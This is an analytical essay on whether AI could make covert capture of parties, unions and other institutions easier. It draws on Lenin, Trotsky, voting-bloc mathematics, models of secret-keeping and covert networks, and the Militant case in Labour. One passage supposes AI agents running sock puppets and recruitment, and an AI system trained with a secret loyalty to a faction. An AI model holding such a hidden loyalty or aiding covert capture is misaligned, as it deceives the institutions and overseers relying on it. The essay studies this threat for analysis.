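# Could AI Make the Covert Capture of Institutions Much Easier?

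## What covert capture is and what AI might change

Covert capture means gaining lasting control of an institution's decisions, through its own posts and procedures, while hiding that the people involved act as one group. The institution may be a political party, a trade union, a church, a ministry or a volunteer software project. A faction is the organised group that attempts the capture, whatever its politics. Exposure is when outsiders learn that the faction exists and who belongs to it. Small factions have tried this for more than a century, usually slowly and with mixed results. People have only recently begun to ask whether artificial intelligence would make it much easier. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, is among those who have warned that AI could help small groups take power.

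Covert capture differs from several similar activities. An open campaign may seek the same posts, but its members say who they are and what they want, so everyone else can take the alliance into account. Lobbyists try to influence the people who hold the posts and don't need to hold them themselves. Spies want information. A spy network may later start steering the institution it reports on, but many infiltrators never do. *‘The Trojan Horse’*, a study of secret Communists in the British Labour Party by the historians Campbell and McIlroy, notes that parties have sent members into rival groups purely to gather intelligence. A military coup takes control by force or the threat of force, and everybody soon knows about it. After a covert capture, the members still vote and the committees still meet, and the results look like the institution's own choices.

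### Lenin, Trotsky and Selznick on method

Most of the early writing on method comes from the revolutionary left, which argued about organisation at length in print. Its term "vanguard organisation" means a small, selective and disciplined body that sets out to lead a much larger movement. Another of its terms, "entryism" (also spelled "entrism"), means joining a larger organisation as an organised group to steer it or take it over.

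Lenin made the classic case for the vanguard organisation in *What Is To Be Done?* (1902), starting from the repeated failures of Marxist students' study circles in 1890s Russia. The students befriended factory workers, printed leaflets and soon went to prison. The police already knew the leaders from their student days. They waited until there was enough evidence to convict a circle's members, then raided it and left a few known people at liberty "for breeding". Lenin quotes a contemporary who put a young agitator's working life at four to six months.

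Lenin's remedy was to give all the secret work to a few people who did nothing else, and to surround them with clubs and unions as loose and open as the law allowed. A rival journal had objected that the police can wipe out a dozen wise men more easily than a hundred fools. He answered that a dozen trained people are much harder for the police to find, and that the need for secrecy should determine how many members there were and who they were. He admitted that such an organization could not be democratic, because party democracy requires full publicity and election to every office, while nine in ten of the organization's supporters must not learn who its members are. Complete trust among comrades would have to replace elections.

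How far this applies to a lawful institution in a free country is open to dispute. Harris (1952), in *Old Fables in New Jargon*, a review in a Marxist magazine, argued that Lenin meant the secrecy for parties that had to operate illegally, that he took the open German Social Democrats as his model, and that his own party let factions form and criticise. Lenin's 1902 text supports the first point, because it limits the case for a small secret membership to autocratic states. His later advice fits Harris's argument less well. His 1920 theses for the Communist International, the worldwide federation of Communist parties, advised parties, including those in democracies, to form Communist groups in every union and association, "mostly open ones but also secret ones" (quoted in Campbell and McIlroy).

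Entryism got its name from an episode in France. The Russian exile Leon Trotsky (1934), in *The League Faced with a Turn*, told his French followers, the Communist League, to join the much larger Socialist Party. His biographer Tony Cliff quotes a member who remembered hardly twenty really active people in the League in 1932, and Trotsky conceded that it was too weak to play an independent part. He thought the Socialist leaders might refuse to admit the League, but most local branches would not. Once inside, his followers would keep party discipline, develop into a faction, and be in constant contact with tens of thousands of workers. He also scolded the League for hiring a commercial firm to distribute its newspaper. He believed that a movement consists of hundreds of dull technical jobs, and that people who will not do them cannot lead anything bigger.

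The French entry was largely open. Both leaderships negotiated it, as Campbell and McIlroy point out, and the terms included some rights to organise as a faction. American Trotskyists also entered their country's Socialist Party by agreement, giving up their press and their factional rights. Yet in both countries the entrants meant to build their own party at the host's expense, and each stay lasted about a year. Fifth International's *The Entry Tactic*, a history from within the Trotskyist movement, quotes Trotsky telling his followers in December 1935 that they had to know how to leave as well as enter. Entry became more secretive as host parties excluded entrants. By 1937 one in ten British Communists was working secretly inside Labour, which had banned them, and later entrants such as the Trotskyist group Militant stayed for the long term.

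The sociologist Philip Selznick turned such practices into a general model in *The Organizational Weapon* (1952), a study for the RAND Corporation. A fellow sociologist, Herbert Blumer, summarises it in *Review of The Organizational Weapon*. Selznick thought Communists cared less about converting the masses or storming the government than about taking over a society's institutions one at a time, such as unions, veterans' associations and youth groups. They did this through a "combat party", an elite of trained and disciplined agents whom the leadership could deploy at will. The party had to gain access to a target group, neutralise rival leaders, get people to accept its hold on office as legitimate, and then mobilise the captured group. Members of small, concealed cadres helped one another into official positions and championed the group's own aims in order to rise within it.

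Selznick's good description of the method is poor evidence that it works. Blumer admired the book but thought Selznick paid too little attention to the many attempts that failed, which is a serious weakness for anybody who wants to generalise from it. Harris was harsher and accused Selznick of building the model partly from his own deductions. Campbell and McIlroy judge that entrism won small successes but never changed the balance of forces in the labour movement.

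### When a faction is legitimate

Organised factions are normal in democratic bodies. Members who agree meet before an election, settle on a candidate and get their friends to turn up. Without such organising, sitting officers would rarely lose. Campbell and McIlroy apply the word entrism only to political parties, because a union takes in everyone in a trade regardless of belief. They write that revolutionaries who organise inside a union are no more interlopers than the Catholics and Conservatives who have done the same.

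Covert capture is objectionable because it involves concealment and broken rules. A voter who sees five independent candidates, when the five have agreed on everything in advance, is voting on false information. Selznick's standard was the commonly accepted rules of controversy, but according to Harris, he also expected democratic movements to have limited aims and a stake in the existing order. If Harris reports him fairly, this added test is a bad one, because how extreme a faction's aims are has no bearing on whether it deceived its fellow members. An open radical would fail the test, and a secretive moderate might well pass.

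Concealment also has honest uses. Lenin's readers faced prison, and union organisers under a hostile employer may have good reason to keep their names secret. Covert capture is clearest when a group hides even though the institution's rules allow it to organise openly, or lies to get in when the rules bar it. Newcomers who arrive together without a common plan are not a faction. The New Statesman's *What is Entryism, and how does it affect political parties?* recounts that thousands of members and supporters of other parties sought to vote in Labour's 2015 leadership election, and that talk of entryism followed. Jeremy Corbyn, who won, replied that the entryism he saw was young people taking an interest in politics for the first time.

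### Five jobs and what they used to cost

Any faction that attempts covert capture has to find recruits, vet them, coordinate them, win posts and stay hidden.

Recruiters used to find prospects by talking to people one at a time. Campbell and McIlroy describe entrists who first looked for sympathetic currents in the host and then converted members who would stay where they were and convert others. Anyone approached by mistake could report the recruiter to the leadership. Such mistakes are hard to avoid because the base rate, the share of a population that has the trait being looked for, is low. Suppose that 10 members in 1,000 would join a secret faction, and that a recruiter judges people correctly nine times in ten. The recruiter will pick out 9 of the 10, along with 99 of the other 990. Those 99 false positives, people wrongly identified as having the trait, outnumber the real prospects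 eleven to one. A defender searching the same list for faction members has the same problem, except that the false positives are innocent people under suspicion.

Vetting is checking whether a person is loyal, able and discreet before trusting them. Lenin saw that in an open party, much of this happens in public view. Everyone in Germany could follow a politician's record in the press and at public meetings, and judge from it whom to elect. A secret group has to vet newcomers itself, using only people it already trusts, and this limits its growth. Ten insiders can vet only as many newcomers as they can get to know well, and Lenin thought it took years to make a professional revolutionary.

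Coordination covers agreeing on a position, passing it on, settling disputes and making sure that people act on it. The faction often votes as a bloc, meaning its members always vote the same way by prior agreement. Lenin wanted to split the wider work into small tasks, so that each helper knew little and the police could prove little. But he also recalled a factory inspector who passed on information and complained that he never knew whether it reached anyone or did any good. Helpers who know nothing lose heart, but telling them more weakens secrecy. The work also took money, since Lenin wanted the party to support gifted workers who would otherwise spend eleven hours a day in a factory.

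Winning posts is slow because the institution decides when they are filled. A union that elects its officers every three years will not change hands in a single year. While they wait, members of the faction have to be useful, which is what Trotsky had in mind when he told his followers to adapt to their surroundings and do menial daily work.

Staying hidden makes the rest of the work harder. Each additional member can reveal the secret, quarrel and leave, or attract notice. Long concealment also changes people. Campbell and McIlroy mention disguised revolutionaries who became genuine reformists, so the faction lost them to the institution it had meant to capture.

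A faction trying to capture an institution covertly was usually limited less by money than by the hours of people it already trusted and the risk of exposure. It could not easily ease one of these limits without worsening the other, because involving more people got the work done sooner but made a leak more likely.

### The claim, the counterclaim and what "easier" means

The claim under test is that covert capture takes far fewer resources with AI. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Such agents might sift a membership for sympathisers, hold long conversations with strangers, keep track of promises and do the dull technical work that Trotsky's followers disliked. They might also run sock puppets, which are false identities used by someone who already takes part under another name. If all this works, the largest reduction would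 be in the number of trusted people needed, because software would do jobs that once required letting another person into the secret. An extreme version needs hardly any human members. Someone trains an AI system to have a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve one person or group, and the institution then hands its own work to that system.

There are two counterarguments. One is that AI helps defenders just as much, since the tools that search a membership for sympathisers can also search voting records for blocs and accounts for sock puppets. The other is that AI makes everything easier except establishing trust between people, which is the real obstacle. A program can rank candidates for a conspiracy, but somebody still has to believe that the chosen candidate won't report it to the leadership. Coordination technology, meaning AI tools that find partners, broker deals,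 settle disputes or check that promises are kept, might supply some of the missing trust, but it might also leave investigators a complete record of the conspiracy.

If AI helps defenders as much as attackers, both attempts and exposures should become more common. If trust is the obstacle, factions will find it easy to approach people but about as hard as ever to recruit them.

"Much easier" can mean four things that one could measure:

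1. Fewer people have to know about the plan.
2. The capture takes less time, from the first recruit to lasting control.
3. It costs less money, including wages and the price of the AI itself.
4. The odds of exposure over the whole attempt are lower.

The four need not change together. Software that contacts a thousand members in a day saves months but also gives a thousand people something to report. Sometimes one gain does bring another, because a faster capture leaves less time for discovery. A faction with a one-in-ten risk of exposure each year has about a 35 per cent chance of staying hidden for ten years, but a 59 per cent chance if it needs only five. The size of the change also matters. Cutting the work by a tenth would not let anyone new attempt a capture, but needing two trusted people instead of twenty would. Easier attempts can still fail, so any of these savings has to be weighed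 against how often attempts succeed.

The evidence on these questions includes mathematical models of the voting power of small blocs and of how long secrets last, and case histories that show what capture required when people did all the work. Researchers have also tested AI systems as recruiters, interviewers and organisers, and their results can be compared with records of real infiltration and real AI use. Threat analysts try to project from this evidence to future cases. Other records show how institutions detected hidden factions, sometimes accusing the wrong people, and which rules kept factions out.

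## Mathematical models of small blocs and kept secrets

Based on voting arithmetic, a faction of a few dozen people could run an institution with thousands of members, at least when the other members don't much care about the outcome. But everyone who joins the bloc also has to keep the secret. Researchers have modelled that problem too, with much weaker data.

### A bloc among people who vote at random

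In the 1940s Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, began to treat majority voting as a problem in statistics. He imagined a yes-or-no vote in which n members choose at random, as if each tossed a coin, while k others vote as a bloc. If each yes counts as +1 and each no as −1, the random votes sum to zero on average. Each vote has a variance of 1 and the variances add up, so the sum has a standard deviation of √n. With 100 random voters the typical margin between the two sides is about 10 votes, and with 10,000 it is about 100.

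The bloc adds k votes to one side and loses only if the others happen to lean the opposite way by more than k. Unless n is very small, the sum closely follows the bell-shaped normal curve, so:

chance that the bloc wins ≈ Φ(k/√n)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above its mean. A bloc with no members at all would still get its way half the time, because Φ(0) is one half. Penrose therefore measured control by the chance that the others' margin is smaller than k, in which case the bloc settles the result whichever side it picks:

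control ≈ 2Φ(k/√n) − 1

If 10 people vote together alongside 100 random voters, k/√n is 1, the bloc wins 84 per cent of the time, and its control is 68 per cent. An exact count of the combinations, with ties split evenly, also gives 68 per cent. If 300 people vote together alongside 10,000 random voters, k/√n is 3 and the bloc's control is over 99 per cent, although it casts less than 3 per cent of the votes.

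Elections to a committee magnify the effect. Suppose a club fills five committee seats in five two-way contests, and the same 10 people vote together each time alongside the other 100 voters. The bloc has an 84 per cent chance of winning any one seat and about a 97 per cent chance of winning at least three, which would give it a majority in the committee's later votes.

Penrose also considered blocs within blocs. The members of a bloc can hold a private vote first and then all follow its result in public, so whoever controls the private vote controls the bloc. He calculated that 15 people could control 99 per cent of the decisions of 100 million random voters through four such layers. Control of 99 per cent takes a bloc of about 2.58√n, so some 25,800 people control the 100 million, about 410 control the 25,800, about 49 control the 410, and 15 control the 49. But the 99 per cent applies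 at each layer, so control over the whole chain is 0.99 to the fourth power, or about 96 per cent.

Lenin's plan for a secret core surrounded by ever looser bodies had much the same structure. This structure is fragile because the 25,800 have to keep obeying the results of private votes that a few hundred people have fixed. If they begin to vote as they please, the 15 at the centre control very little.

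A bloc also takes influence away from everybody outside it. *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) shows this with nine people who vote at random. With no blocs, each has a 27 per cent chance of casting the deciding vote. If three of them agree to all vote the way most of the three prefer, each of the three has a 39 per cent chance and each outsider has 16 per cent. The six outsiders can respond by forming two blocs of three, but then all nine voters have a 25 per cent chance, less than the original 27 per cent. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everybody ends up worse off when each person makes the move that is best for them.

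Gelman calculates that members who want the most individual influence should form a bloc of about 1.4√n, or 44 people in a body of 1,000. A disciplined faction has no reason to stop at that size, because its leaders care about the power of the whole bloc and very little about each member's say in it. Other members still have an incentive to form a counter-bloc, but only if they know the faction exists. A faction therefore gains votes by hiding, even where nobody would punish it for organising openly.

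### When the other members have opinions

Random voting is a generous assumption for the bloc. Suppose that each of the other members votes against it with a probability of 55 per cent and for it with 45. Their votes now sum to −0.1n on average, with a standard deviation still very close to √n. To win about 98 per cent of the time, the bloc has to cancel the lean and then cover two standard deviations of bad luck:

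k ≈ 0.1n + 2√n

| Other members voting | Bloc needed if they vote at random | Bloc needed if they lean 55 to 45 against it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 63 | 163 |
| 5,000 | 141 | 641 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 1,200 |

When the other voters lean slightly against a faction, the margin due to that lean grows in proportion to their number, while the margin due to chance grows only with the square root. In a small branch meeting, the lean adds only a few votes to the number the faction needs, but in a large membership it accounts for most of them. A faction of 63 would almost always win a vote alongside 1,000 indifferent colleagues, but it wins only about 12 per cent of the time if they lean slightly against it. Alongside 5,000 colleagues, a faction of 141 would be enough if they were indifferent, but with the same lean it has less than one chance in a million.

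Turnout matters for the same reason. Suppose a union has 5,000 members outside the faction, who lean 55 to 45 against it. If they all vote, the faction needs 641 people. If only 1,000 of them vote, it needs 163, assuming all its own members vote. Low turnout therefore lets the faction succeed with 478 fewer people who could reveal the secret.

Exposing a hidden bloc can change opinion and turnout at the same time. In an invented but not extreme example, 1,000 indifferent members usually vote, and a hidden bloc of 100 wins 99.9 per cent of the time. If a newspaper names the bloc and 2,000 members come to the next meeting, leaning 55 to 45 against it, the same 100 people win about 1 per cent of the time, even though nobody has expelled them or changed a rule. The formula also holds opinions fixed during the contest, whereas experiments on committed minorities have tested how far a small, determined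 group can shift them.

Even when an electorate has no known lean, its members don't vote independently, as coin-tossing models assume. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the random-voting model against the results of American and European elections and rejected it. If people voted at random, the chance that a single vote decides an election would be proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters. In the data it was roughly proportional to 1/n. Large electorates therefore produce fewer close results than coin-tossing would, which leaves a small bloc fewer elections it could tip.

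The simplest correction that Gelman and colleagues discuss gives every voter the same probability of choosing one side but makes that probability uncertain, for instance centred on 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 points. They consider even this too crude for real elections, but it greatly weakens Penrose's larger example. Among 10,000 voters, the shared swing typically moves the margin by 1,000 votes, compared with 100 from coin-tossing, so the control of a bloc of 300 falls from over 99 per cent to about 23 per cent. For 10 people alongside 100 voters, control falls much less, from 68 per cent to 52 per cent.

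Uzunova replies on Penrose's behalf that he meant crowds of people with no view on the question before them. This defends the mathematics but narrows its scope. Many decisions inside institutions fit that description, such as choosing a minutes secretary or wording a standing order, and a patient faction can win many of them. Gelman himself keeps random voting as a default for legislatures, where an observer may have no idea how members will vote on a minor matter. But indifferent people also tend to stay at home, which leaves the faction facing those who cared enough to come. The formula works fairly well for minor votes in small bodies but poorly for contested elections in large ones.

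### How long a group can keep a secret

If a faction needs 63 people, or 163, how long can they all keep its secret? Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a model of leaks to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer could not have stayed secret. In the model, N people know the secret, and each has the same small probability p of revealing it in any one year, on purpose or by accident. The model assumes that a single leak ends the conspiracy and that outsiders never discover anything by themselves.

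The chance that nobody leaks in a given year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that somebody does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as the expected number of fatal leaks per year and applies the Poisson formula for rare, independent events, in which the chance of no event at all is e raised to minus the expected number. The probability of exposure within t years is then:

L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

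For small groups the inner bracket is almost exactly p times N, so the risk depends on the number of people multiplied by the number of years. Ten people who keep a secret for ten years run about the same risk as 100 people who keep it for one. Because the yearly rate can never exceed one, the formula gives even a secret shared by a million people a 37 per cent chance of lasting the year. That is far too high, but the problem hardly affects groups the size of a faction.

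The model's results depend heavily on p, which Grimes had to estimate from three secrets that came out. He assumed that the probability of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each one came out, and then solved for p. The first was PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency, which the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis until Peter Buxtun exposed the study in 1972. The third was that examiners at the FBI's forensic laboratory had been giving courts unsound evidence, which Frederic Whitehurst revealed.

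| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p | Exposure in ten years, 100 people | Exposure in ten years, 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0000041 | 0.4% | 4% |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 | 0.4% | 4% |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 | 21% | 89% |

Grimes deliberately used head counts that are too high. The 30,000 are the agency's entire staff, most of whom can't have known about PRISM, and the 6,700 come from the health service's present-day officer corps. Counting too many people makes each person look less likely to leak. Grimes was arguing against believers in vast conspiracies and chose assumptions that favored them, which is also why he based his conclusions on the lowest p of the three. The FBI figure, which comes from the smallest group, is more useful for judging a faction.

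That figure is also uncertain. Grimes reports that 28 agents did the discredited hair analysis, but he used 500 because Whitehurst's disclosures covered the wider department. With 28 people, p is about 0.0044, and a group of 100 would have a 97 per cent chance of exposure within ten years. He also counted from 1992, when Whitehurst began writing to his superiors. Had he counted from 1932, when the laboratory opened, p would have been about 0.00002 and the same group's risk only 2 per cent. Reasonable people could differ on these choices, so this one case can give anything from 2 to 97 per cent.

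If p = 0.000245 is taken at face value, the 63 people who can outvote 1,000 indifferent members run a 14 per cent risk of exposure over ten years. The risk is 32 per cent for the 163 who can beat a mild lean and 77 per cent for the 641 needed alongside 5,000 voters. Informed opposition therefore forces a faction to grow, and the larger group is easier to expose. If software replaced some of the people who know the secret, N would fall and so would the risk.

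The people in these three cases were employees who came across a secret at work. A faction picks its members for loyalty, which ought to lower p, but they must also deceive colleagues for years and may quarrel with each other, which could raise it. Grimes accepts that p will vary with how invested people are in the secret. Nobody has measured p for a political faction.

The published model also contained a mistake, which nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment posted on the journal's website three days after the article appeared. For groups that shrink over time, Grimes had used the current size in a formula that holds only when the size is constant. His curves for such groups rose and then fell, which would mean that an exposed secret could become secret again. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced the faulty step with a sum of the risk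 over the whole period. The mistake did not affect the results for groups of constant size, which include all the percentages given here.

The corrected version suits factions better because they grow. If a group grows steadily from 10 people to 100 over ten years, its risk at the FBI value of p is about 12.5 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for a group with 100 members throughout. Slow growth gives some protection, but the faction also waits longer for its votes.

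In the discussion that nmrqip started, Martin Robbins objected that nobody could derive a general value of p from three numbers, one of them more than 50 times the others. The journal's handling editor, Chris Bauch, answered that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. His answer is a decent defence of an argument about moon landings, where even the lowest p implies that a secret shared by 411,000 people would leak within a few years, but it doesn't help determine whether 100 people can keep a secret for a decade.

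### The secrets that nobody has found

In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, the independent scholar Hagen (2022) examines four sources that academics cite for the view that conspiracies usually come to light. He considers Grimes's article perhaps the best of them, but finds that its argument fails. He concludes that the general claim remains poorly supported and that there are good reasons to think some types of conspiracy do not tend to fail.

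The most damaging objection is that the data leave out secrets that are still hidden. If 100 factions each have a 2 per cent risk of exposure per year, about 18 will be exposed within ten years, on average a little before the five-year mark. A researcher who knows only about those 18, and who assumes, as Grimes did, that the chance of exposure had reached one half by that average time, will put the yearly risk at about 14 per cent. That is seven times too high, because the estimate leaves out the 82 factions that stayed hidden.

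Grimes raised this possibility himself. He thought that his other cautious choices outweighed it, and added that even small conspiracies such as Watergate have quickly come to light. But we know about Watergate because it failed, so it has the same defect as the other three. His inflated head counts push the estimate of p down while the missing cases push it up, and nobody knows which error is larger.

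His own cases also cast doubt on the assumption that one leak is enough. Whitehurst sent his superiors several hundred letters between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. Others had questioned the Tuskegee study in the 1960s, years before Buxtun brought it to public attention. A union member who tells a branch official about a secret caucus may also be ignored, especially if the official belongs to it. Exposing a faction therefore also depends on whether anyone acts on the leak, which the model leaves out.

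Missing cases will distort any history of covert capture, because historians depend on defectors, trials, police files and opened archives. A faction that took over a small charity in 1975 and never quarrelled has left no such evidence, so its success goes uncounted. Tiny factions that collapsed within months have mostly left no evidence either, which hides easy failures and biases the record in the opposite direction. Known cases can show how factions worked and what gave them away, but not what share of all attempts succeeded.

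### Secrecy against efficiency

The models so far have assumed that each member is equally likely to give the group away, regardless of who knows whom. In practice, a member can betray only the people he knows about. Lenin's small, separate tasks would limit that damage, but people who never meet find it hard to trust one another or act together. The review *Mathematical Models of Radicalization and Terrorism* (Chuang and D'Orsogna, 2019) ranks the balance between security and efficiency among the most important influences on how terrorists connect with one another.

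*How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) models how a criminal group chooses who should hold compromising information on whom. If Ann gives Bob evidence against herself, Bob can punish her for letting the group down, so she has a strong reason to cooperate. But if the police catch Bob, the evidence he holds leads them to Ann too.

Their four-person example shows how the best structure depends on the risks. The group gains 1 for each person who confides in somebody and loses 2 for each person the police catch. Two of the members, here called Anna and Boris, each have a one-in-four chance of being caught on their own account. If Anna confides in Boris, the added risk is that the police catch him (1/4) and through him catch her, when they would otherwise have missed her (3/4). The expected loss is 2 × 1/4 × 3/4, or 3/8, well below the gain of 1, so the two should confide in each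 other.

Carla and Dmitri each run a higher risk, β, of being caught. If Carla confides in Dmitri, she is caught too if the police catch him, which has probability β. If she confides in Anna or Boris, who already know about each other, she is caught if the police catch either of them, which has probability 1 − (3/4)², or 7/16. When β is below 7/16, the group does best as two separate pairs. When it is above, Carla and Dmitri should both confide in the safer pair, who become a hub.

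In the model's general results, when all members run a similar risk of being caught, the best structure is either no links at all or isolated pairs. When the risks differ widely, the best structure is a hierarchy around the one or two people the police are least likely to catch, with the most exposed members tied to them and, in some cases, separate pairs in between. If the police follow the criminal activity rather than individuals, the group may do best with a hub who takes no part in the activity and so never attracts attention.

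Baccara and Bar-Isaac show that spreading surveillance evenly isn't always best. Where even surveillance would lead a group to form pairs, the authority can do better by leaving one person unwatched and watching all the others equally. The group then gathers around the unwatched person, which works less well for it than the pairs did. The result assumes that the group knows whom the authority is watching, which a real faction would often have to guess.

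Most of a faction's everyday activity inside a party or union, such as having coffee, phoning one another and going to meetings, is lawful. Baccara and Bar-Isaac note that when a group's daily business is legal, investigators can only watch individuals. If the members run similar risks, the best structure in their model is then either pairs or complete isolation. But the links in the model represent who can betray whom, and it leaves out communication. A voting bloc needs communication, because all 63 members have to hear the same candidate's name before the ballot, and 31 pairs that know nothing of one another can't agree on one.

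*The Influence of Secrecy on the Communication Structure of Covert Networks* (2008) treats the choice of a communication network as a bargain between secrecy and the flow of information. If every member is equally likely to be exposed, the best network is either a star, in which everybody talks only to a central person, or one in which everybody talks to everybody. The choice depends on how likely an outsider is to detect any one contact. For ten people, a star has 9 contacts and the all-to-all network has 45. The all-to-all network spreads information faster, so it is better when outsiders rarely notice contacts, but the star is safer when they often do, because no connected network has fewer contacts to notice.

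The star does well partly on the assumption that its central person is no more exposed than anyone else, which is hard to believe when all nine others phone that person. Once the risk depends on a person's position in the network, the best shape becomes cellular, with small groups and few connections between them. In the journal version a year later, Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009) found that the best shape also depends on how information flow is scored. The best network resembles a ring with extra links, or a wheel with a hub and a rim, when scored on average performance, but is closer to a windmill, with separate vanes that meet in the middle, when scored on the worst case.

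Real covert networks are hard to observe, but police sometimes arrest many of a network's members at once. In December 2008, in an operation called Perseo, Italian police arrested 99 people who were trying to rebuild the Sicilian Mafia's top council around Palermo. In *Organizing Crime*, Battisti, Lavezzi and Musotto (2022) reconstructed the network from the arrest warrant, in which Italian prosecutors must set out the evidence for and against each suspect. They found 470 links among the 97 men who had at least one, about a tenth of all possible links. Two contacts of the same man were linked to each other 41 per cent of the time, and no two men were more than five links apart.

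To test whether secrecy had affected the Mafia's network, Battisti and colleagues simulated ordinary social networks with almost the same numbers of people and links. Simulated networks that matched the Mafia's tendency to form closed circles had a longest path of 4.2 steps on average, compared with five in the Mafia's. In those that matched its longest path, 53 per cent of a person's contacts knew each other, compared with 41 per cent in the Mafia's. The Mafia's network was therefore slightly more stretched out, or slightly less cliquish, than an ordinary one. They interpret this as a sacrifice for secrecy, since men who don't know each other can't inform on each other.

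The direction of the difference fits the theory, but the gap in path length is less than one step, and the comparison is with computer-generated networks. A real union or trade association of the same size would have been a better test. This is also another network that failed to stay hidden, and the data on it are incomplete. The police didn't catch everyone, and they recorded links to the neighbouring province of Trapani without exploring them. When the warrant described a man as the contact for a district, the researchers linked him to every member of that district whom it named, although they report that other ways of coding such links gave reassuring results.

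Well-connected men in the Perseo network tended to have contacts who knew few others. This is the reverse of most social networks, but it is what one would expect in a hierarchy. The bosses were not always at the centre, however. One key figure had few links while a relative had many, much as Baccara and Bar-Isaac would predict for a leader who shields himself behind someone he trusts. A defender who looks for the best-connected person in a suspected faction may well find a trusted associate instead of the leader.

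Such trust takes a long time to build. Battisti and colleagues explain the network's local clusters partly by how members are recruited. An existing member introduces each new recruit, and can watch a neighbour for years before introducing him. Being born into a Mafia family is a sufficient guarantee. The organisation also accepted slow communication when it had to. Bernardo Provenzano, the last "boss of the bosses", sent his orders on small paper notes, which helped him evade the police for nearly 40 years.

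## Case histories of parties, unions and churches

Two organisations tried to capture the British Labour Party covertly within fifty years, and both left records. The first was the Communist Party. Labour barred Communists from individual membership in 1925 and introduced a list of proscribed organisations in 1930. From 1933 the Communist Party secretly sent people into Labour while continuing to operate openly outside it. These entrants, who made up a tenth of the Communist Party's members by 1937, campaigned for a "popular front" with other anti-fascist parties and for Labour to accept the Communist Party as an affiliate. Campbell and McIlroy, drawing on a police report about the Communist Party's Central Committee, conclude that its London organiser had helped supervise the policy of sending Communists in, though he later maintained that the party had only asked new converts to stay in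 Labour. Both campaigns failed, and the Communist Party dropped the tactic during the Second World War. By the 1950s it was publicising evidence against Trotskyists who were secretly entering Labour.

### Militant, a newspaper with branches

The Trotskyists who lasted longest inside Labour belonged to a small group called the Revolutionary Socialist League. Labour expelled the League's main rival in the early 1960s and other groups soon left, so the League faced little competition. In 1964 it launched a newspaper, *Militant*. Peter Taaffe, who edited the paper and in effect ran the group, later said it had no more than 40 supporters nationwide at the time, some of them inactive.

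Militant used its newspaper to get round a Labour Party rule. The party's constitution excluded unaffiliated political organisations that had their own programme and propaganda, or branches in the constituencies. Anyone could read a newspaper and agree with it, so Militant claimed to have no members, only supporters of the paper. Sigoillot (2025), in *Militant and the Trotskyist MPs in 1980s Britain*, reproduces the supporter's card, which had a picture of Trotsky reading an American paper of the same name, and regards it as effectively a membership card. The secrecy was only partial. The Labour MP Clare Short told Ferguson (2021), in *The New Vanguardists*, that everybody knew these people acted together, but she realised how far it went only when a relative took a job at the paper.

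Militant recruited mainly from the Labour Party Young Socialists, the party's youth section, which it controlled from the early 1970s. This control gave it a seat on Labour's National Executive Committee, which would have to approve any action against Militant. In 1976 the executive appointed Andy Bevan, a known Militant supporter, as the party's youth officer. The prime minister, James Callaghan, tried to stop the appointment but lost by 15 votes to 12.

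Militant vetted recruits slowly at first. A former supporter told MacGregor (1986), in *The history and politics of Militant*, that newcomers served about six months' probation. They had to master the group's positions on subjects from Marxist economics to Ireland and prove that they would do the work. Until then they could attend only the educational part of meetings, and existing supporters decided whether to let them in. Under this system Militant grew from about 40 people to about 500 in ten years. Around 1978, according to another former supporter, it began to sign people up as soon as they showed an interest and train them afterwards. Within five years it had several thousand supporters.

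One of the new recruits was Michael Gregory, who joined the Blackburn Labour Party and then Militant. In the summer of 1982, disturbed by what he had found, he went to the local MP, Jack Straw, and agreed to act as an informer. Ferguson thinks hurried training made such defections more likely, which is plausible, but one case can't prove it. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, also reportedly had some thirty agents close to Militant's MPs.

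The minutes that Gregory passed on read like those of any small political party. Members caucused before Young Socialist and constituency meetings, paid subscriptions, and discussed expelling a man for laziness. When the Blackburn branch reached 17 people, headquarters told it to split in two, despite strong dissent. Members had to accept that Militant's parliamentary candidates would deny any connection with the organisation. Militant's contact on Labour's executive was telling it which MPs were behind the push for expulsions.

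Militant's main cost was labour. In October 1982 it had 138 full-time organisers for about 3,300 supporters, or one for every 24, not counting head-office staff. Sigoillot puts the group's staff at its peak at 250, and the journalist Michael Crick puts it at over 300, when the Labour Party itself employed about 200. Many of the regional organisers lived on state benefits and expenses. Supporters paid for most of the rest, and one rally in 1985 raised £26,587. Much of the work was keeping lists, chasing subscriptions and arranging meetings, which an AI agent could now do in place of a committed supporter.

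### Liverpool

Militant won three seats in Parliament, but its greatest success was in Liverpool. Massey, a historian of the party, points out that Militant never had a majority among the city's Labour councillors. But it held the chair, vice-chair and secretaryship of the District Labour Party, which brought together delegates from wards and unions across the city. Militant was strong enough there to get friendly council candidates selected.

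The local party was easy to enter because so little happened in it. One student supporter became treasurer of his ward without wanting the post. Then the city lost almost half its manufacturing jobs between 1979 and 1984, and the council became its largest employer. Ian Lowes, a Militant supporter and the senior shop steward of the council's manual workers, brought a couple of hundred members of his union into the Labour Party. From 1983, the year Labour won the council, delegates from his union and the transport workers' union effectively controlled the District Party.

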